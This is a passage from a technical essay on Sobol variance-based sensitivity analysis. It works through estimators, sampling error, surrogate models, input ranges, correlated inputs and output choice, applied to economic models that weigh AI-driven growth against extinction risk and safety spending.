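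Most software fills A and B with a quasi-random sequence, a list of points chosen to avoid both clusters and gaps. Sobol' also devised the best-known of these sequences, which is most balanced when N is a power of two, which is why N is 4,096 here. Puy and colleagues call quasi-random points the safest choice for a model of unknown behavior, although ordinary random numbers may do better when interactions among many inputs are important. The spending model has only five inputs, so quasi-random points seem the better default for it.

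The unscrambled Sobol sequence begins with 0.5 in every column, so the first rows of A and B are identical and contribute nothing to the sums for the indices. Losing one row is harmless with thousands of rows but wasteful with a few dozen. Scrambling the sequence avoids the problem.

### Sampling error and negative indices

A true Sobol index lies between 0 and 1, but an estimate can fall outside that range. Saltelli's first-order formula averages positive and negative products, so the estimate can easily be slightly negative when the true index is close to zero. Jansen's first-order formula can also give a negative estimate, because it subtracts one estimate from another. Jansen's formula for the total index cannot, because it averages squares.

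In the six-solution example, the true S of ξ is 0.04. With 1,024 random rows, Saltelli's formula has a standard error of about 0.04, so roughly one estimate in six would be negative. With 4,096 rows, the standard error falls to 0.02, and 3% or 4% of estimates would be negative. Subtracting the mean output from every result before applying the formula nearly halves the error again without extra model runs. Jansen's estimate of the total index is more precise. Its standard error is about 0.01 at 1,024 rows, and the true value is 0.24 (own calculation).

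Analysts usually estimate this error with a bootstrap. They draw N rows at random, with replacement, from the completed rows, recalculate the indices, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate confidence interval. This requires no new model runs. However, the bootstrap treats the rows as independent, which quasi-random points are not, so the intervals are only a guide.

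Puy and colleagues illustrate this in the sensobol paper with a standard test function, a product of eight terms, for which the exact indices are known. With 10,240 runs, they estimated the leading input's S at 0.72, with an interval from 0.58 to 0.85. The exact value is also 0.72 (own calculation). The third input's estimated S was 0.025, with an interval from −0.005 to 0.054. The runs were enough to clearly identify the leading input but not to show that the third had any separate effect, since its interval includes zero.

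A negative estimate should therefore count as "too small to measure at this sample size". Setting it to zero hides useful information about the error. If an index is very negative, or its interval is entirely below zero, the cause is more likely to be too few rows or a coding mistake, such as swapping the wrong column.

Another check is to add an input that cannot affect the output, such as the discount rate in the basic run-time model, where it cancels out. Saltelli's first-order formula and Jansen's total formula both give exactly zero for it, because changing the discount rate leaves the output of every row unchanged. Jansen's first-order formula gives an estimate that varies around zero, and its size shows how much noise to expect in other small indices.

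*Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) explains that the classical formula is biased, although the bias shrinks in proportion to the number of samples. For indices below about 0.1, it recommends an unbiased estimator that Owen proposed in *Better estimation of small Sobol' sensitivity indices* (2012), which uses four sets of input values instead of two. In the earlier willingness-to-pay example, V and the waiting time had first-order indices of 0.08 and 0.04. Owen's estimator would be relevant if someone needed those indices precisely, but adding rows is easier for a model that solves instantly.

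### Choosing an estimator

Dozens of formulas use the same matrices, but some are more accurate than others. In *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020) tested eight formulas for the total index on thousands of randomly generated functions. They varied the number of inputs from 3 to 100, the number of runs from 10 to 1,000, the input distributions and the sampling method. Jansen's formula was among the best at both ranking inputs and estimating the indices. The correlation between its ranking and the true one was typically about 0.9, compared with only 0.2 to 0.35 for four of the others. Those four sometimes reversed the true ranking and often produced total indices below 0 or above 1.

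Jansen's formula ranked inputs almost perfectly once it had 40 to 60 runs per input, or 200 to 300 runs for Jones's five inputs. Estimating the shares accurately takes many more, and the 28,672 runs above amount to over 5,700 per input. The comparison may slightly favor Jansen's formula, because it used that formula on a large sample to calculate the "true" indices. All the best formulas did noticeably worse with skewed input distributions, which analysts may well choose for extinction risk.

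Another option is a symmetric pair of formulas from *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020). The usual formulas can produce an estimate of S larger than the estimate of ST for the same input, which is impossible for the true values. The symmetric formulas prevent this, but they need 2N(k + 1) runs, or 49,152 for the spending model with N = 4,096. In the comparison of eight formulas, the symmetric total index performed well but no better than Jansen's for the same number of runs.

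Applied work seems to be settling on Jansen's formulas for estimating Sobol indices. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) uses them for both indices, citing their stability in strongly nonlinear models. They are a reasonable choice for growth-risk models too.

An analyst who has only ordinary random draws, with no hybrid matrices, can still roughly estimate an input's first-order index by sorting the draws by that input and dividing them into perhaps 30 bins. The estimate is the variance of the bins' average outputs divided by the total output variance.

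Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2026) refined this method in *Global Sensitivity Analysis*. They sort the draws by one input and pair each draw with the next. The two draws have nearly the same value of that input and unrelated values of all the others, so they can stand in for a row of B and a row of A_B⁽ⁱ⁾. The input's first-order index is then the covariance between the paired outputs divided by the total variance. One sample gives every first-order index, however many inputs there are.

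If Jones kept the 10 million draws with their inputs, this method could produce all five first-order indices without solving the model again. But the result behind its confidence intervals assumes a smooth model, and the best spending share has a kink where it reaches zero. The method also gives no total indices, which matter in a model with so many interactions.

### When a surrogate model is worth building

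A surrogate, also called an emulator or metamodel, is a fast statistical approximation to a model that is slow to run. The analyst runs the real model a few hundred or a few thousand times, fits the surrogate to the results, and estimates the indices from the surrogate.

Whether a surrogate is worth training depends mostly on how long one solution of the model takes. At one millisecond each, the 28,672 solutions for the spending model take about half a minute. At one minute each, they would take 20 days, whereas 500 runs to train a surrogate would take a little over eight hours (own calculation).

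Two kinds of surrogate are common. A Gaussian process predicts the output at a new point from nearby runs and also estimates its own error. A polynomial chaos expansion writes the output as a weighted sum of specially chosen polynomials. Le Gratiet, Marelli and Sudret (2016), in *Metamodel-based sensitivity analysis*, explain that the Sobol indices can be computed from the weights in a polynomial chaos expansion without further sampling. Gaussian processes make it easier to attach confidence intervals to the indices.

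Francom and Nachtsheim suggest 10 to 100 runs per input for a Gaussian process, and 100 to 1,000 for surrogates based on regression trees or splines. In their ten-input test, a spline surrogate fitted to 1,000 runs matched the indices that another method had found with two million runs. Estimating the indices directly from about 1,000 runs left large uncertainty. The surrogate was the most accurate option until the number of runs reached the tens of thousands, after which direct methods could be more accurate.

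A growth-risk model could need a surrogate if, like Aschenbrenner's, it followed an economy year by year and chose the best mix of consumption and safety at each date. A game between competing laboratories could also need one, because each run requires finding an equilibrium. Climate-economy models already pose this problem. *Solving stochastic climate-economy models* uses neural networks to approximate the value of future welfare at each date, then reports Sobol indices for six outputs and five uncertain inputs.

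*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes a two-stage approach for such models. A neural network first learns the best policy as a function of both the state of the economy and the uncertain parameters, so the analyst does not have to solve the model again for each new set of parameters. A Gaussian process then approximates the output of interest, and the analyst adds model runs where the approximation error is largest. The Sobol calculation can then use millions of points.

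None of this is worth doing for Jones's three models, and a surrogate could make the results for the spending share worse. The best share is exactly zero in a third of the draws and then rises steeply. A smooth polynomial would round off that corner and predict negative spending for some draws, and those errors would carry over into the indices.

Surrogates are more attractive when the sample is fixed. In *An Adjusted Ersatz Discrepancy for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, Lo Piano, Lachi and colleagues (2026) used test functions and a hydrological model to compare several ways of analyzing an existing sample. A polynomial chaos expansion gave the most accurate total indices. Their own method counts the empty cells in a grid laid over a scatterplot of one input against the output. They recommend it only for quick screening.

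### Software and a practical order of work

Free software covers all the standard methods. In R, the "sensitivity" package has the widest selection, including Morris designs and many Sobol estimators, and Yu and Joseph cite a 2026 release. The sensobol package concentrates on Sobol indices, with four first-order and eight total-index formulas, bootstrap intervals and the check that uses an input with no effect on the output. SALib does Morris and Sobol analysis in Python, and UQLab does both in MATLAB. For readers new to the subject, *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) applies seven global methods to the same model and lists the R packages for each.

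Before any sensitivity analysis, the analyst should test the code on a problem with a known answer, such as the willingness-to-pay formula φ × p0 × V, whose exact indices come from the earlier decomposition. For the spending model, A and B together contain 8,192 ordinary draws, and the share with zero spending should be within about one percentage point of Jones's 33.1% (own calculation).

If a model has many inputs or is slow, it helps to screen the inputs first by running 10 to 20 Morris trajectories and looking for inputs whose μ* is close to zero. *A Mathematical Model of Hematopoiesis during Systemic Infection* (2025), a study of blood-cell production, started this way because its model had too many inputs for a Sobol analysis. Discarding an input that matters is a serious mistake at this stage, because no later step would reveal it. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* describes a variant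 that guards against this by running extra trajectories for the inputs that look least important. Jones's five inputs don't need screening, but a model that combined run time, longer lives and safety spending might have 20. Screening those with 20 trajectories would take 420 runs, compared with 90,112 for a Sobol analysis with 4,096 rows.

**An input should be fixed only if its μ* or total index is negligible.** In a population growth model that Puy and colleagues analyze in the sensobol paper, the growth rate has an S of only 0.03 but an ST of 0.76, because its effect depends almost entirely on the initial population. Lo Piano and colleagues note that fixing an input at a random value causes an average squared error of twice its ST times the output variance. For V in the willingness-to-pay example, that is double the error from fixing it at its mean.

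To estimate the indices, the analyst builds A, B and the hybrids for the remaining inputs, starting with perhaps 1,024 rows, and calculates S and ST with bootstrap intervals. The analyst also plots the output against each input, because neither index shows the direction of an effect. For ξ in the spending model, the plot would show average spending rising and then falling.

To check convergence, an analyst can double the number of rows until the indices are stable to the precision the decision requires. With random sampling, halving the width of an interval takes four times as many runs, so pinning down the second decimal place can soon take a very large number of runs. More runs cannot rank inputs whose true indices are equal. In Jones's spending model, for example, φ and p0 have identical true indices because they enter only as a product and both have uniform distributions starting at zero.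 If their estimates still differ by much more than their intervals allow after several doublings, there is probably a mistake in the code.

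## How the assumed ranges decide which input ranks first

In Jones's table of risk cutoffs, utility curvature (γ) accounts for two-thirds of the variance or almost none of it, depending on whether the analyst includes the row for nearly logarithmic utility. A Sobol index depends on both the model and its input distributions, so a ranking of inputs is only as reliable as the ranges assumed for them. For some of these inputs, there is very little evidence to base a range on.

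### One row of Jones's table

The table combines three values of γ (1.01, 2 and 3), two growth scenarios (10% a year or infinite consumption) and two mortality rates (1% a year or half that). If all twelve combinations are equally likely, the cutoffs average 34%, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. Their variance divides up as follows (own calculation):

| Piece | All three values of γ | Only γ = 2 and γ = 3 |
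|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 68% | 2% |
| Mortality | 10% | 98% |
| Growth | 7% | 0.2% |
| Curvature and growth together | 13% | 0.1% |
| Other interactions | 2% | under 0.1% |

The average cutoff is 70% for γ = 1.01, 18% for γ = 2 and 14% for γ = 3. Utility has an upper bound at all three values, but at γ = 1.01 the bound is so far above today's utility that it hardly limits the gains from growth. Moving from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the average cutoff by 48 percentage points at γ = 1.01 and by less than 2 at γ = 2. This difference explains the large interaction between curvature and growth, which gives growth a higher total index than mortality (21% against 12%) despite its lower first-order index.

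Equal weights on the three values of γ imply a one-in-three chance that utility is nearly logarithmic (γ = 1.01). If the analyst lowers that probability and splits the rest equally between γ = 2 and γ = 3, curvature and mortality tie for first place at about 5% (own calculation), and which one ranks first depends on whether the probability is above or below that level.

### Curvature

Economists estimate γ from people's behavior, and the estimates vary with the kind of behavior they study. In "A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion" (2006), Raj Chetty inferred it from working hours. If extra income quickly lost its value, people would work much less after a raise, and most don't. Using 33 studies of labor supply, Chetty found an average γ of about 1. A value above 2 would require a bigger cut in hours than any of those studies found.

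Saving behavior suggests higher values of γ. People with a high γ dislike uneven consumption, so higher interest rates do little to make them postpone spending. In "Measuring Intertemporal Substitution" (2015), Tomas Havranek examined 2,735 estimates of people's willingness to shift consumption over time and corrected them for selective publication. In Jones's utility function, the corrected estimates for people who own financial assets imply a γ of roughly 2.5 to 3.3. Havranek considered most of the evidence inconsistent with values equivalent to a γ below 1.25.

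Expert opinion is closer to Chetty's result. "Discounting Disentangled" (Drupp et al., 2018) surveyed more than 200 specialists, whose median answer for γ was 1 and whose mean was 1.35. An analyst who trusts the savings evidence would drop Jones's top row, while one who trusts the labor evidence or the specialists would give that row far more than a 5% chance.

The data thus support a range of about 1 to 3 for γ, but they all come from ordinary changes in income. Jones's models use the same γ to value consumption that is 55 times today's level, or infinite. Nobody has been observed making choices at that level of wealth, so extending these estimates that far is a matter of judgment.

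As with the run times, the lower end of the range needs the most care: starting it at 1 or 1.25 matters far more than ending it at 3 or 4. For infinite consumption with unchanged mortality, the cutoff is 93% at γ = 1.01, 57% at 1.1 and 32% at 1.25 (own calculation), then falls much more slowly, to 7% at 2 and 3% at 3.

### Extinction risk

The evidence on extinction risk consists of people's stated probabilities. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One version of the extinction question asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and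 a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers.

These answers date from 2023. The methodology *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which organized the survey, mentions a 2024 round, but its results were not yet out when the page was written. The survey question is also broader than the models' input because it covers disempowerment, which humanity might survive, whereas the catastrophe in Jones's models kills everyone.

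In a newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Any extinction within five years would count as such a catastrophe, so a consistent forecaster's probability of sudden extinction can't be higher than these figures and is probably lower.

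Survey estimates depend heavily on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean of 50.5% on a question adapted from the researcher survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference between the audience's and researchers' answers partly to self-selection, and partly to changes in the question and more than two years of AI progress.

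Language models' estimates vary much less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the researchers' question to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. This narrow range is weak evidence that the true uncertainty is narrow, because the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, so their answers are far from independent.

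The choice among these sources can change which input ranks first. Willingness to pay to remove the risk is the product of the mitigable share (φ), the risk without spending (p0) and the value of remaining life (V). In the table, φ and V keep Jones's ranges, and only the distribution of p0 changes. For the AI researchers, p0 has a beta distribution, which is limited to values between 0 and 1, with the survey's median and mean. For the language models, p0 has a uniform distribution over the middle 90% of their answers. The entries are first-order indices (own calculation).

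| Distribution of p0 | p0 | φ | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones: uniform, starting at zero | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| AI researchers: median 5%, mean 16.2% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Language models: 3.5% to 15.8% | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

The risk and the mitigable share tie with Jones's distribution. The risk ranks first with the researchers' answers, and the mitigable share ranks first with the models' answers. The researchers' distribution is probably the most defensible, though it treats each answer as equally credible and each respondent as certain of it. None of the differences in the table come from a change in what is known about φ.

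The run-time model uses a yearly hazard, so probabilities over longer periods have to be converted to yearly rates. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the experts' 10% comes to about 0.14% a year, and their 2% to about 0.03%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario Gan uses, puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% over an 18-month period of very fast AI progress, which is a rate of 92% a year (own calculation). Jones's 1% and 2% lie between these figures but span only a small part of the range.

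Lowering the hazard reverses the earlier ranking for the run-time model, in which the hazard accounted for 44% of the variance and curvature for 28%. With hazards of 0.1% and 0.2%, which are closer to the experts' medians than the original 1% and 2%, curvature accounts for 78% and the hazard for 11% (own calculation). The ranking changes even though the ratio between the two hazards is the same, because running the AI is now worthwhile in all four cases, so the curvature γ always affects how long to run it. The resulting run times are hard to take seriously, since with logarithmic utility the best ones are 440 and 940 years of 10% growth.

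### Growth boost

The evidence on growth consists of forecasts and historical comparison. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The median forecast in every group was that US GDP would grow by 2.5% a year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, which has the same title, the economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% in 2050, with an 80% interval from 1% to 7%.

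Jones's 10% is above that interval. Jones chose it to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and other economists consider such rates possible. Karger and colleagues cite a model by Anton Korinek in which productivity growth could exceed 18% a year. Acemoglu, however, calculates that AI adds only 0.07 percentage points to yearly productivity growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* gets growth of 20% to 30% by assuming that once machines can do all essential work, output grows as fast as computing hardware has historically improved.

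A compromise range would hide a disagreement about mechanisms. One side expects energy, regulation and slow adoption to hold growth back, while the other expects machines that can replace workers to remove the shortage of labor. A uniform distribution from 2% to 30% would put more than three-quarters of its weight above the economists' interval. A mixture of distributions, such as a high weight on 2% to 7% and a smaller one on 10% to 30%, represents the disagreement better.

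Karger and colleagues also decomposed the variance of the experts' forecasts. Disagreement about long-run economic outcomes came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how quickly AI would improve. Watching AI capabilities improve may therefore do little to narrow the range for the growth boost.

With the economists' figures, the case for accepting risk mostly disappears when γ is 2. If AI raises growth to 3.5% and leaves mortality unchanged, the cutoff is 2.1%, compared with 4.9% at 10% growth. In the run-time model with a 1% hazard, the AI is worth running only if growth exceeds 6%, so at 3.5% growth the best run time is zero for every γ (own calculation). GDP growth is a proxy for growth in consumption per person, but the difference between them is small compared with the 6.5-percentage-point gap between 3.5% and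 10% growth.

### Discounting and the value of a life-year

The discount rate is partly an ethical choice, so a survey can show what specialists consider reasonable but can't measure a true value. In the survey by Drupp and colleagues, the median rate of pure time preference (the discount applied to future well-being only because it comes later) was 0.5% a year. The mean was 1.1%, and the most common answer was zero.

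Jones's r is the rate of time preference minus the birth rate, which is about 1.1% a year in the United States. The baseline r of 1% therefore corresponds to a time preference of about 2.1%, nearly twice the specialists' mean. The alternative r of −0.45% corresponds to about 0.65%, close to their median.

The cutoff model doesn't work over the specialists' full range. At their median, r is −0.6%, so if AI halves mortality to 0.5%, the combined rate r + m is negative and welfare is infinite. With zero time preference, welfare is infinite even without AI (own calculation). An analyst therefore has to truncate the range where the model stops working, even if lower values are plausible.

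In the singularity case, the ranking still depends on whether near-logarithmic utility (γ = 1.01) is included, even with Jones's two discount rates. With it included, curvature accounts for 51% of the variance, mortality for 22% and discounting for 6%. Without it, mortality accounts for 62%, discounting for 17%, their interaction for 21% and curvature for about 0.1% (own calculation).

The value of a life-year (v) has the best data of any input, because economists can observe how much extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $13.2 million for 2023. The Environmental Protection Agency's standard figure is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or about $11.2 million in 2023 dollars.

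Earlier, updating only consumption reduced v to about 4.5 and made a short run worthwhile at a 2% hazard. Updating the value of life as well raises v to about 5.9 with the transportation figure and 5.0 with the environmental one (own calculation). At either value, the best run time at that hazard returns to zero.

For sensitivity tests in 2016, the Department of Transportation recommended values of a statistical life from $5.4 million to $13.4 million, around a central $9.6 million. Jones's range for V is similar, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the baseline. Both ranges describe what Americans will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. Extending the range for V to include Chevalier's much lower estimate from asteroid defense would move its lower end to about a tenth of the baseline and raise V's first-order index for willingness to pay from 0.09 to 0.21 (own calculation). How precisely we know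 V depends on whether payments for personal safety are the right measure of what society should pay to avoid extinction.

Jones chose a halving of mortality as an example of an impressive medical advance and notes that it is "a large change". This range is not based on data or a survey, yet mortality accounts for 98% of the variance when γ is 2 or 3.

### Safety effectiveness

Jones's range for safety effectiveness (ξ), from 0 to 0.99, covers nearly every possible value because there are no measurements to narrow it. Gan's model shows how much the results depend on ξ and how far a model can be calibrated without data.

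The model follows an AI lab from the point where AI fully automates software engineering to the point where it surpasses top human experts at almost everything. The lab divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, which Gan writes as S (here a quantity of knowledge, not a Sobol index). The monthly hazard is

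(hazard from the current model + hazard from advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard, and the knowledge keeps lowering the hazard from later models. Catastrophe here means permanent loss of human control over AI, which is broader than extinction.

A regulator wants to promise two things: that the hazard never exceeds a ceiling, and that no AI milestone arrives more than a year late. The limit on delay matters because a rival could otherwise overtake the lab. Gan tests whether the promises are compatible:

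1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be 2.82 a month. The ceiling is 0.0492, so safety research must reduce the hazard by a factor of about 57, or 5.8 halvings.
2. At the productivity Gan assumes, a lab that uses all its computing power for safety research needs 2.9 months per halving, or about 17.2 months in total.
3. At full speed, development takes 18 months. Adding the permitted year of delay gives 30 months.
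4. If safety research is less than 17.2/30 = 0.57 times as productive as assumed, the lab can't build enough knowledge in time, whatever policy the regulator chooses.

Even 0.57 is optimistic, because a lab that spends all its computing power on safety never develops the final model. Gan describes a policy that works at 0.69, in which the lab spends a year on safety research alone and then repeats the full-speed path. By then its computing power has grown fourfold, so development needs only an eighth of the total and most of the rest can go to safety. This depends on early knowledge remaining useful. If half of it became obsolete as models improved, the policy would need research to be more productive than Gan assumes.

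Gan derives the assumed productivity of safety research from two judgments by the AI Futures Project: that full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and that a system of outside risk assessments and government limits would reduce this to about 40%. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause and calculates that, to achieve this reduction, a month of safety research at the usual level must remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

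That figure is sensitive to the second judgment, and a difference of 20 percentage points in one group's forecast is enough to change the conclusion. If the regulated path still carried a 50% chance of catastrophe, refitting the model with the same ceiling would raise the minimum time for safety research from 17.2 to about 22 months. At 60%, the minimum would rise to more than 31 months, and the two promises would already be incompatible at the fitted productivity (own calculation).

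The overall level of risk, which ranked first for willingness to pay with the researchers' answers, has no effect on the required productivity in this setting. Gan reruns the scenario with full-speed probabilities of 25%, 10% and 5%, and the required productivity doesn't change, because the ceiling falls in proportion to the hazard.

A wide range is appropriate for Jones's ξ, but a uniform distribution over that range is still an assumption. It implies a 10% chance that spending a year's GDP on mitigation would remove less than about a tenth of the mitigable risk, and the same chance that it would remove nearly nine-tenths or more. Someone who thinks safety research either works well or barely works would assign more probability to both ends of the range.

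### When inputs depend on each other

The ranges so far treat each input separately, but the growth boost and the hazard probably rise together. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 five times higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress, and economists also expect faster growth in the rapid scenario.

Sobol's decomposition assumes independent inputs, and a small example shows what goes wrong when they are dependent. Under logarithmic utility, the best run time is 1/h − v/g, so hazard and growth don't interact. Suppose growth is 10% or 20%, the hazard is 0.8% or 1%, and v is 6. For the lower and higher hazard respectively, the best run times are 65 and 40 years at 10% growth, and 95 and 70 years at 20%. Each value is equally likely throughout the table, but in the second and third columns, particular pairs of growth and hazard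 occur three times out of four (own calculation).

| | Independent | Fast growth usually with high hazard | Fast growth usually with low hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of run time | 381 | 194 | 569 |
| Growth: first-order index | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Growth: total index | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Hazard: first-order index | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Hazard: total index | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.21 |

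The second column is the likely case for AI. Its first-order indices add up to only 0.52. If the inputs were independent, that would mean interactions cause almost half of the variance, but the model has no interactions. The sum is low because the inputs are correlated. Fast growth suggests a high hazard, and their effects on the run time partly cancel, so learning either one alone reveals little about it.

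In the third column, each first-order index is larger than the corresponding total index, which is impossible with independent inputs. An analyst who learns the value of growth also learns a good deal about the hazard, so growth's first-order index is high. Its total index is low because growth adds less information once the hazard is known. The first-order index still measures the value of learning an input first, and the total index the value of learning it last, but together they no longer divide the variance into separate and joint effects.

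A first-order index above the total can also indicate estimation error. In *The Token Efficiency Index*, Wong, Das and Dhami (2026) computed Sobol indices for a score of how efficiently organizations spend money on AI. One of the score's three inputs had a first-order index of 0.69 and a total index of 0.48. They attribute this to a correlation of −0.30 between that input and another. But they also say their estimator draws each input separately from its own distribution, which removes the correlation from the sample. With independent draws, the true first-order index can't exceed the true total index, so noise in the estimates seems the likelier cause. A larger sample would settle the question, because a gap caused by noise would shrink.

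The simplest way to handle inputs that depend on each other is to group them. An analyst could treat growth and hazard as one input, "how powerful the AI is", and draw the pair from a joint distribution. If the group is independent of the remaining inputs, its first-order and total indices have their usual meanings, but the analyst can no longer tell whether growth or hazard matters more. If every input depends on every other, there is only one group, and its index is 1 by definition.

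Shapley effects keep the inputs separate. They use a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The analyst imagines learning the inputs one at a time, records how much more variance each new input explains, and averages this over every possible order to get each input's share of the variance. The shares are never negative and always add up to 1, even when inputs are dependent. In the second column above, the share is 0.63 for growth and 0.37 for the hazard (own calculation).

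When inputs are independent, Shapley effects divide each interaction equally among the inputs involved, so each effect lies between the first-order and total indices. For Jones's twelve cutoffs, curvature accounts for 75% of the variance, growth for 14% and mortality for 11% (own calculation). Growth moves above mortality because it receives half of its large interaction with curvature.

A Shapley effect averages over all the orders in which someone might learn the inputs, so it no longer corresponds to a specific question about learning or fixing one of them. It can also be positive for an input the model doesn't use. Cho and Joseph show that if the output equals one input, and a second input has a correlation of ρ with the first, the second has a Shapley effect of ρ²/2. For example, the discount rate has no effect in Jones's basic run-time model, but if it had a correlation of 0.9 with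 the only input that does, its Shapley effect would be 40% of the variance under the same assumptions.

Proportional marginal effects, a newer measure that Cho and Joseph build on, avoid this problem by giving little or no credit to such stand-ins. In one of their examples, an input with a tiny direct effect gets a Shapley effect of 0.20 because of its correlation with an important input, while its proportional marginal effect is about one in two million. The proportional marginal effect is better for understanding how the model works but worse for deciding what to study, because learning the stand-in's value would reveal a lot about the important input. Both measures require comparisons across every subset of inputs, which is easy for Jones's five inputs (32 subsets) and slow for twenty (more than a million).

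Grouping growth with hazard is probably the best starting point for growth-risk models, because it requires only one judgment about dependence and gives indices that are easy to interpret. Shapley effects are more useful when several inputs are related and have no natural grouping.

### Testing whether a ranking survives

The direct test is to repeat the analysis with other plausible distributions. The table below shows the first-order indices for Jones's cutoffs (own calculation), again with equal weights on every combination. Each row changes only the assumption listed.

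| Assumed values | Curvature | Mortality | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's table | 68% | 10% | 7% |
| γ = 1.5 instead of 1.01 | 11% | 87% | 1% |
| Growth of 3.5% or 7% instead of 10% or infinite consumption | 24% | 68% | 3% |
| AI cuts mortality by a tenth instead of half | 74% | 0.4% | 9% |
| γ is 2 or 3, and AI cuts mortality by a tenth | 35% | 59% | 5% |
| γ is 1.01 for certain | – | 6% | 90% |

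Each of the three inputs ranks first in at least one row. The third row keeps nearly logarithmic utility, yet mortality still ranks first, because curvature matters most when growth is extremely fast. The economists' growth forecasts are therefore enough to change which input ranks first, even with Jones's range for γ.

Repeating the analysis takes little computing time. Even a slow model doesn't always need new runs, because the analyst can reweight the existing draws. A draw gets more weight if it is more likely under the new distribution than under the old one, and less weight if it is less likely. Reweighting can't cover values outside the original ranges, so it helps to start with wide ones. Reweighting also becomes unreliable if a few draws carry most of the weight.

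Analysts should report the input distributions next to the sensitivity indices and name any alternative distribution that changes the ranking. Where possible, they should also give the size of the change needed, as with the 5% probability of near-logarithmic utility. A reader who disagrees with the assumed range for γ can then compare that threshold with their own view without repeating the calculation.

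## Which output to decompose: amounts, logarithms and yes-or-no outcomes

In Jones's spending model, safety effectiveness (ξ) ranks below the size of the risk when the question is how much to spend on safety, but above it when the question is whether to spend anything. The model and input ranges are the same in both cases. A Sobol analysis needs a single number as its output, so the analyst must first choose one of these questions, and that choice can change how the inputs rank.

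### Four outputs from one model

In Jones's model, safety spending is worthwhile only if the first-dollar ratio, aφp0W, is greater than 1. All five uncertain inputs enter this ratio. The table gives first-order indices for four outputs under Jones's distributions (own calculation). The yes-or-no output equals 1 if any spending is worthwhile and 0 otherwise. V and T stay at their averages in the column for the best share, but all five inputs vary in the other columns.

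| Input | Best share of GDP | First-dollar ratio | Logarithm of the ratio | Spend anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety effectiveness (ξ) | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Mitigable share (φ) | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Risk without spending (p0) | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Value of remaining life (V) | fixed | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Years until the danger (T) | fixed | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
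| Interactions | 0.27 | 0.39 | none | 0.33 |

ξ drops behind φ and p0 in the first column because spending first rises and then falls with ξ. The average best share is about 3% of GDP when ξ is 0.1, 11% when it is 0.4 and 6% when it is 0.95 (own calculation), so learning ξ narrows the answer less than one might expect. The first-dollar ratio always rises with ξ, so there is no such cancellation in the other columns.

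### What taking logarithms changes

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the logarithm of the first-dollar ratio has one term for each input:

ln φ + ln p0 + ln V + ln(−ln(1 − ξ)) + ln(T × (1 − T/40) × 0.99^T)

Since the inputs are independent, the variances of these terms add up. They are 1 for φ, 1 for p0, 0.09 for V, 1.61 for ξ and 0.04 for T, for a total of 3.74. Their shares of the total are 27%, 27%, 3%, 43% and 1% (own calculation). There are no interactions, so each input's first-order and total indices are equal.

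ξ ranks above φ and p0 only under the exact formula. φ and p0 must tie because the logarithm of any uniform variable that starts at zero has a variance of exactly 1, whatever the upper limit. The ratio contains −ln(1 − ξ), which grows much faster than ξ when safety work is very effective. Jones's approximation replaces this expression with ξ, which would make the three inputs tie at 32% each (own calculation).

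A log scale measures proportional differences, which is useful when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, as they do for extinction risk. The standard deviation of the log ratio is 1.93, which corresponds to a factor of about seven in either direction. The log scale also makes the model's structure easy to see, because doubling φ adds 0.69 to the log ratio whatever the other inputs are.

In money terms, the interactions still account for 39% of the variance of the ratio itself. Reporting only the log decomposition could lead readers to think that each input can be studied separately.

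Taking logs also gives a lot of weight to very small values. The lowest tenth of φ's range contributes 63% of the variance of ln φ, compared with 24% of the variance of φ. Many of those values make no difference to the decision, since the best share is zero whether the ratio is 0.001 or 0.1. The lower end of each range therefore matters even more than usual. If φ ran from 0.1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, its share of the log variance would fall from 27% to 11%, while its first-order index for the plain ratio would fall only from 0.12 to 0.09 (own calculation).

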